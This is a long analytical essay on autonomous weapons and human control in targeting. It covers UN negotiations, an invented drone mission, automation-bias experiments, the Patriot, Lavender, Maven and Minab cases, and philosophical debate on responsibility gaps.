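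Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

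None of these standards permits an attack on a civilian lorry. The table therefore applies them to an earlier decision in the invented mission, which was to let the drones keep searching when jamming cut the link at minute 40.

| Standard | Could the drones keep searching after minute 40? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if the weapon had passed the required senior review and the search stayed within the time and area the commander intended |
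| United Kingdom | Yes, if the ministry judged preset limits to be enough in a valley with civilian traffic |
| NATO | Doubtful, because nobody could deactivate a drone that misbehaved |
| UN draft of December 2025, successor to the one the 42 states endorsed | Yes, if the brigade could anticipate the effects and had limited the search, and the drones could shut themselves down |
| ICRC | No. Launchers are a permissible type of target, but civilians were present and nobody could intervene |
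| China | Unclear. The drones lack some features of the banned class, but nobody could suspend them as the accepted class requires |
| Russia | Yes, if Russia itself regarded the preset limits as human control |

Most of these standards do not cover the cyber agent. The American directive excludes cyber capabilities, and the UN and ICRC texts deal with weapons. NATO's principles do apply, and would count against the brigade if no operator could have stopped the agent before it disabled the hospital's network.

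### Whether control before launch can be enough

In 2025, the chair of the UN group asked delegations the central question of whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. States can leave this question open when the system has a working communications link, because an operator might intervene later. Without a link, the commander can exercise control only before launch.

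The case that it can be enough runs as follows.

1. The law puts its duties on the people who plan and decide on an attack, and one attack can include several strikes.
2. Those people meet their duties if they have good grounds, when they decide, to expect lawful effects.
3. Limits on area, time and target type can provide such grounds, even for targets that nobody has yet seen.
4. The limits still hold when the link fails.
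5. The loss of the link therefore does not remove the control that the law requires.

Existing weapons support this argument. A gunner cannot recall a shell, and the crew of a "fire and forget" missile may be unable to stop it, but few people would say that the gunner or the crew lacks control. Turkey's delegate took a similar view when the expert group finished its work, saying that references to control should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

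The opposing case starts from the individual target.

1. Somebody must judge whether this particular object may be attacked at this particular time.
2. The commander of an autonomous weapon approves only a target profile, a general description that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect.
3. Between launch and strike, a vehicle can change its use, civilians can arrive and soldiers can surrender.
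4. Without a link, nobody can learn of the change or stop the attack.
5. Control before launch therefore leaves out a judgement that somebody has to make.

Article 36 (2024) traces the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons to the second of these premises, because the user does not know the specific target or exactly when and where force will fall. This also answers the comparison with artillery. A gunner chooses a point on the map and the shell lands there within a minute or two, whereas the drones in the invented mission selected the point themselves, 55 minutes after the last moment when anyone could have stopped them.

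Much of the disagreement is about whether a person must judge the attack as a whole or each target. The duty of precaution in Additional Protocol I supports judging each target, because it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Those who think control before launch is enough can reply that the duty covers only what is feasible, and that nobody can check an image they never receive. But the brigade chose drones that would continue without a link, when it could have ordered them to return. An army should not be able to avoid the duty to check targets by choosing a weapon that makes checking impossible.

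The third premise of the first argument is partly factual, and whether it is true depends on where the drones are used. Suppose their software mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for a launcher, and that errors are independent. If the drones inspect 300 civilian lorries, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − (499/500)^300, or about 45 per cent. If they inspect ten, it is about 2 per cent. If the busy valley, with its 300 civilian lorries, also contains three launchers and the drones attack all of them, they will make on average 0.6 mistaken attacks for every three correct ones, so about one strike in six will hit a civilian vehicle. Real errors are not independent, because similar vehicles can be mistaken in the same way. If a building firm sends twenty lorries carrying pipes down the same road, the software could make the same mistake twenty times.

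The same drone with the same orders could therefore be under adequate control over an empty firing range but not over a supply route. Control before launch can be enough if the commander has good evidence about what the weapon will meet and how it will respond, and if neither is likely to change before the search ends. The brigade in the invented example had a boundary on the map and a type of target, but its orders did not shorten the search when the link failed, and nothing suggests that anyone had counted the lorries.

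### The UN text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. On the same day, the chair made the same distinction as the American directive between a specific group of targets and a class of targets, so the report also covers the drones in the invented mission.

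EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the wording could cover much more. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. A sensor or an analysis program that feeds a targeting network might count as part of the weapon. The brigade's planning tool, which supplied the search area, could be such a component, although the states may not have intended that.

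The drafts behind the report divided control between the time before use and the time during it. Before use, the December 2025 version asked states to:

- put a responsible chain of command in charge and have a human assess the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- test the weapon in realistic conditions and train the people who will use it.

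Under the draft, the system could not significantly change its mission parameters during use without human intervention. States would also have to ensure that they could deactivate it in time "and/or" that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. If "or" applied, a drone without a communications link could comply by carrying a timer, but "and" would also require a way for someone to reach it. The draft thus leaned towards accepting control before launch, provided that the limits were tight and the effects foreseeable.

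A few days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep these measures and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". But the final wording, as the Turkish delegate and the chair cited it, requires "control and human judgement". Because the text no longer explicitly says that control must be human, a state could argue that software enforcing a boundary provides the required control.

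American and Russian diplomats removed other safeguards on the last day, *The Washington Post* reported. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays that they deleted the requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that users take ethics into account. They also deleted a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. This deletion bears most directly on the lost link, because if the provision had survived and applied to each target, drones that nobody could contact could not have attacked a vehicle they had found themselves.

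The July draft also prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. This ban appears to have survived, since Turkey still listed the paragraph containing it as mandatory on the final day. It is the part of the text that best supports opponents of the brigade's mission, who could argue that the commander had no basis for predicting what the drones would hit. However, Turkey read the mandatory paragraphs as restating states' existing duties, and said that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a human authorised earlier.

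Austria told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that the result fell well below its expectations and that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. But in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### What states decided in Geneva

The main question on autonomous weapons at the CCW's review conference in November was whether to start those negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they begin. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News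 International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over the preceding six months. The US wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that existing law already governs how states fight.

On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. It put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the group has no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call for meaningful human control. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told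 the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The decision also left open how much control a person must have once a weapon is out of contact. A binding protocol that required only "control and human judgement" would let Russia and Austria keep interpreting those words differently. Before 2028, a commander who sends out drones like the brigade's will have to rely on the existing law of armed conflict and on national policy. Whether the drones may continue the search after the link fails will depend largely on which country's army the commander serves in.

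## When human approval is only a formality

On paper, an army can meet almost any standard of human control by having a person approve the attack. The approval may come before launch, as with the brigade's search area, or seconds before impact. In both cases, it is evidence that somebody had the formal power to refuse, but not that they could have noticed a reason to. The problem arises most often with decision-support tools, because they always leave the formal decision to a person.

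### What a real approval needs

To stop a mistaken attack, an approver needs enough time to examine the proposal and some information that does not come from the system that made it. The approver must also be competent to judge the target, know where the system tends to fail, and be free to refuse without suffering for it. One way to test an approval is to ask whether the approver would have passed a wrong proposal as readily as a right one. If so, the approval recorded the approver's name but had no effect on the outcome.

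Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, met most of these conditions on 26 September 1983, when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Malvisi (2026), in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, recounts that Petrov broke protocol by declining to confirm the attack to his superiors. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. That expectation came from his own understanding of nuclear war, so a satellite fault could not affect it. But he was not free to refuse without penalty, since his superiors later reprimanded him, by his own account for leaving his logbook incomplete.

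A tool can remove any of these conditions while a human still gives the approval. The table applies the conditions to the only human approval in the hypothetical mission.

| Condition | How a tool can remove it | The commander's approval of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| Time | It produces proposals faster than the staff can examine them | Probably met, since there was one area to consider |
| Independent information | The screen shows only the data behind the proposal | Missing, unless somebody consulted a source the tool had not used |
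| Competence | Staff lose practice, or never learn where the software fails | Doubtful, if the commander did not know that the drones could mistake pipes for launch tubes |
| Freedom to refuse | Superiors count targets, so a refusal looks like obstruction | Met on paper |

Giving reviewers more time cannot make up for a lack of independent information. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 targets, and 50 are wrong because a database is out of date. A reviewer who checks recent photographs might catch 40 of the errors, but one who checks the same database will find that all 50 proposals match their entries, however long the review takes.

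### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that people do this even when other evidence contradicts the output. She concludes that simply placing a human in front of the machine creates a false sense of security.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that came close to simulating a decision to strike, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw a rapid series of images labelled as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the images again without its label and had to say which it was. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire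 a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but participants did not know this. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their final answers were much less accurate than their first ones.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an earlier study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, had a larger and more varied sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, first alone and then, in most groups, with a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI could therefore make an officer more likely to defer to it. Participants also relied more on an adviser described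 as highly competent, human or AI, so some apparent automation bias may be ordinary deference to expertise.

Professionals do not simply obey software either. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers AI recommendations that either matched or contradicted their professional judgement. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched, and explaining the AI's reasoning made no difference. This is reassuring if the officer's first judgement is sound, but if the officer and the software share a mistaken belief, such as that a compound is a naval base, the software's agreement will only make the officer more confident.

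People can agree with a machine often without being biased, because it makes sense to follow advice that is usually better than one's own judgement. Bias is better measured by how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Holbrook's team could isolate the harm from deference because the robot's advice was uninformative. Real targeting software is right more often, so deferring to it is more reasonable, but its errors are also rarer and harder to notice.

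None of these tasks can show how often officers approve bad targets in war. The participants were not risking lives, sleep-deprived or under pressure from a commander waiting for an answer. In combat, fear of missing an attacker might make people defer more, while training and the prospect of an inquiry might make them more careful. The experiments also tested individuals, but a real target passes through a chain of analysts, lawyers and commanders, who may each catch an error or assume that someone else already has.

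### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Patriot battery's computer detects and classifies objects in the air, and the crew can decide whether to fire or leave that decision to the computer.

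In 2004 the Ministry of Defence published the findings of the British board of inquiry into the first shooting. The board found that the computer had classed the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that category were too broad. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had no access to the wider picture of air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

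The crew did decide to fire, but with little time, almost no independent information and training that discouraged doubt. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in a theatre with some 60 Patriot units. This created millions of occasions on which a battery could observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone eventually.

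The crew's part in the second shooting is less clear. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes operators who saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered the launchers to be ready. According to Scharre, they did not mean to fire yet, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this is right, nobody approved that engagement, although people were at the controls. In such cases, blame can easily fall on the crew, even though others had set the classification criteria and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment.

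### The reported use of Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation that human approval was only a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an article based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, in +972 Magazine. The officers said the system rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

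According to the article, the army approved broad use of Lavender's lists after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer said that people had often served only as a "rubber stamp". Those wrongly listed reportedly included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who had the same name or nickname as a militant.

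One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, but this estimate is rough because the rate comes from a sample of a few hundred. Even an officer who diligently followed the reported procedure of checking that each target was male would have approved most of these errors if, as seems likely, most of the people wrongly marked were men.

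The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the legal definition.

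Both sides agree that Lavender existed and that analysts used it, but they disagree about how much its output determined who became a target and how thoroughly anyone checked. The review times and the error rate come from anonymous officers, and neither the army nor the magazine has published records that would settle the disagreement. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army could have a rule requiring independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. Logs showing how long each file was open, what else the analyst consulted and how many names analysts rejected would be better evidence of what analysts did than the rule is.

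### Maven

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Maven now shows many kinds of intelligence on one screen, where staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. According to Just Security, American forces used Maven as early as 2019, in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

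Maven also greatly reduces the number of people who handle a target. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the targeting output of the 2003 Iraq campaign with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier operation. Many of the people no longer needed would have done routine work, but some would have opened the file on a target for other reasons and could have noticed that something was wrong.

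The Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows in the war against Iran. These workflows helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 2.9 minutes. That average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, since many officers work in parallel and planners prepare fixed targets long before a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

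### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

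The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Sources told the Washington Post (2026) that by 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had indicated that US forces carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error. The military then opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

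Central Command received the findings in April but wanted to examine the matter further. An official said the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, KEYT reported. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the document until after the November elections at the earliest.

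On 17 September, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the possibility that the missile hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighbouring military site. American forces had aimed at the school building, but this does not mean that they knew it was a school. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also found grounds to suspect a war crime in a separate strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the two attacks killed at least 178 civilians.

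Most accounts of the cause begin with old data. Planners believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Semafor reports that a fair amount of information about the school was public, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Anyone who checked the target only against the old data would probably have accepted it as a military site. Software could have compared old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this.

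Other reports suggest that warnings did exist. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated prompts from the Pentagon's target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times* and Bloomberg, reports that the military missed a note saying that the site was a school. It also describes flaws in the military's target database and delays in replacing it.

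AI's role in the Minab strike is still disputed. The military has confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign, but that did not answer the more than 120 House Democrats who asked in March whether these tools had played a part at Minab, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* shows. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of the CIA, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Semafor's sources blame people and outdated data, not AI.

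These claims can all be true at once. Maven may have put forward a site that an old database already listed as a base, and an officer may then have approved it. In that case, the software would have passed along an existing mistake faster. No public evidence so far shows that an AI system misidentified the building, so it would be wrong to call Minab an AI error. It would also be wrong to treat human approval as evidence that the software did not matter, because the speed of the process may have been one reason nobody checked the file.

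If CNN's sources are right, people skipped a check that the software had prompted them to make, so automation bias doesn't describe the failure well either. The missing conditions would then have been time and independent information, and time would have been short largely because of the pace commanders had chosen.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its findings, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They worried that AI leaves less time to intervene. The hearing appears to have been *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which put the Lavender article in its record. The five witnesses came from universities, think tanks and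 human rights groups. The Pentagon sent no witnesses, so the hearing could not establish who had approved the school as a target or what they had seen.

### Would people do better without the tools?

Militaries made the same kind of mistake before AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby but had the wrong location for it, and the military's databases still showed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours, and those watching interpreted what they saw as signs of a bomb plot. The strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

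Better software might have prevented some of these deaths. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could supply the independent information the reviewers lacked, if it used a different source from the original target file. Since Minab, US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir, which makes Maven, now promotes its technology as a way to protect civilians.

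Kahn argues more broadly against insisting on human control of every step. Navy pilots launching an F/A-18 from a carrier keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than they can. Under the flight manual, they are to "attempt to remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. The example shows that more human control can lead to more accidents. But catapult launches are much alike, and engineers can measure how often the computer fails. Targeting is less predictable because the enemy hides and deceives, and errors are harder to count because staff may never learn that a building they destroyed was a clinic.

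Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) starts from the danger of too little human control. It describes how quickly armed forces are adopting AI for life-and-death decisions, including choosing targets and weighing civilian harm. If governments restrict such software, a ban on tools that propose targets would be easier to defend than a ban on tools that look for reasons not to strike, since a false alarm from the second kind usually only delays a strike.

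Published accuracy figures cannot settle the argument. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Recognition software has improved greatly since then. The figures also don't measure the kind of error made in a case like Minab, where the building may have been perfectly visible but the record of its use was wrong.

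To test fairly how the software affects staff decisions, an army could give similar teams the same deadline and the same past target files, including some with known errors, such as a school recorded as a barracks. It would randomly assign each team to work without the software, with it, or with it and a compulsory check against recent images. It would then compare the teams by the share of protected sites they approved and the share of valid targets they rejected.

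*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment of this type with students in a simulated flight task. When the automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. The aid was otherwise highly reliable, which is probably why students stopped looking at their instruments. Targeting staff might behave differently, but the result shows why a test must include cases that the software gets wrong.

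A lower error rate would not guarantee less harm, because the tools also increase the number of strikes. If an unaided staff attacks 300 targets and 2 per cent are wrong, it makes six mistaken strikes. With a tool that halves the error rate but allows 1,000 attacks in the same period, it makes ten. Supporters can reply that a faster campaign may end a war sooner and save lives overall. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness before the Lantos commission, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

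## Whether autonomy leaves no one responsible

The failures reported at Minab, an outdated record and a skipped check, were human failures. For two decades philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which everyone does their job properly, a machine kills someone it should not have, and no person meets the conditions for being responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The two original arguments

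The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article about machines that learn. Ordinarily, a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground it can cross, and then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. The argument has five steps:

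1. People are justly responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore cannot predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
4. So neither of them is justly responsible for what it does.
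5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion for war. In his example, an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. He argues as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
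2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent, because they could neither control nor predict what an autonomous weapon would choose.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
5. Nobody else is left.
6. Using the weapon is therefore wrong.

### Whether every death in war needs someone to answer for it

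Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that an army treats its enemies "like vermin" if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible. The premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that ordinary war already has accountability gaps. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) discusses Heller's example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he genuinely but mistakenly believes it is an enemy tank. Heller regards this as an accident rather than a crime. He concludes that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they make the gap larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

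Bo replies that the existing accountability gap is not inevitable. It persists partly because the law mainly targets intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to address unintended harm. No one can compare the two gaps cleanly, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and some errors are partly human and partly mechanical, as when an officer wrongly approves a name from a machine's list.

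A "larger" responsibility gap could also mean either more mistaken strikes with nobody found at fault or a larger share of them. Suppose human crews make 20 mistaken strikes and inquiries find someone at fault for five, while autonomous drones make 12 and inquiries find someone at fault for one. With the drones, the number of mistaken strikes with nobody found at fault falls from 15 to 11, but their share rises from 75 per cent to about 92 per cent.

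Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that justice requires a culprit for each death. They compare military robots to a bridge, which engineers build to a tolerance level, a required degree of reliability that balances the cost of building against the danger of failure. If rain of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame. Similarly, they argue, an army could use robots that sometimes kill civilians, provided that the robots expose those civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk is as low as the technology allows. Someone might still owe compensation for these deaths, but nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap".

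Their comparison has to cover whole campaigns, not single strikes, because a more accurate weapon may also lead to more attacks.

### The programmer and the machine

The second premise applies only to developers who took proper care. If a developer carelessly released software that confused pipes with launch tubes, Sparrow would hold the developer responsible. If the developer had warned the army about the confusion, responsibility would pass to those who used the weapon anyway. The disputed case is that of a developer who did not know and could not reasonably have found out. Sparrow compares this developer to a parent whose children have grown up and left home.

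The comparison between developers and parents is weak for present-day weapons. Unlike parents, developers choose the training images and set how confident the software must be before it attacks. They cannot predict each decision, but they can often estimate the software's error rate. Matthias's argument has a similar weakness, because it depends on machines that keep learning in use, and a drone may fly with exactly the software its developer tested. His remarks on neural networks apply better to such a drone, because testers can observe how a network behaves but cannot inspect it to find everything it has failed to learn. If nobody tests the software on lorries carrying pipes, it could pass all its tests and still misidentify them.

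The premise about the machine is harder to reject. Sparrow holds that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way people take seriously, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Fining a company works because it harms the interests of people in the company, as Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. A drone has no such people, so the fact that courts punish companies, which cannot suffer either, does not show that a drone could be punished. Sparrow adds that if machines could suffer in this way, an army would gain nothing morally by sending them to die in place of soldiers.

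### The commander

Sparrow supports the premise about the commander by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but do not understand their actions well enough to bear responsibility for them. In his view, nobody fully controls these children, so nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion. They think Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, is plainly responsible for the killings that followed. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is only nearly competent to do it, and that the negligent person is responsible for the result.

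This defeats the comparison, but it does not show that a careful commander is responsible. Kony was wrong to arm children at all, but a commander who uses a well-tested weapon within its approved limits may not have been negligent.

Even a careful commander, however, can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular harm. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target but not which ones, and Sparrow accepts that the officer is responsible for the deaths they cause. The brigade's commander could not have known that this driver would die, but anyone who sends drones to hunt launchers on a road used by lorries can foresee that they may hit a lorry. On the figures assumed earlier for a busy valley, the chance of that was nearly one in two. Himmelreich, another philosopher, also explains the commander's responsibility in terms of control, but he limits the claim to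 commanders who had a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon and risk harm.

Sparrow argued that future weapons that really choose their own targets could not be compared to artillery, because they would be more than inaccurate guns. He meant machines with something like beliefs and values of their own, and thought existing weapons still resembled artillery. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubted that the Russian drone that killed three people in Ukraine that summer was fully autonomous, because people had chosen gas tanks as its target and aimed it towards a particular filling station. A drone that mistakes pipes for launch tubes also has no aims of its own, so even on Sparrow's account the officer who sent it could be responsible.

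Refusing to use AI does not free a commander from responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, argues that a commander who chooses a less discriminating human process over a more precise AI system accepts avoidable harm. The argument holds only if the commander has good evidence that the system would be more precise on that mission.

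### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think that a person can become responsible by agreeing to it. Someone of high military or political rank would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the weapons do in return for the prestige of the office. This person would need no other connection to a particular killing. Blaming such a person would normally be scapegoating, but Champagne and Tonkens argue that informed consent makes it fair. They do not endorse the weapons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers a related arrangement in which people use a kind of contract to authorise an autonomous system's later actions.

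Consent may make the punishment fair to the officer, but the driver's family still gets no explanation if the general who signed knows nothing about the mission. An officer who would lose a promotion by refusing to sign also has not consented very freely. The main benefit would come before any harm, because a general whose career depends on how every drone in the force performs has a strong reason to demand good test results before signing.

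### Responsibility shared among many people

The fifth premise, that nobody else is left, omits the staff who accepted the search area, the officials who approved the weapon and the politicians who set the pace of the campaign. Including them raises what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it becomes hard to identify anyone as responsible. The official who explained the delay in the Minab inquiry described this kind of problem.

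Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in an air strike that kills civilians can believe they were not to blame, even when no AI is used. The specialist who estimates civilian casualties may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the decision rested on good information.

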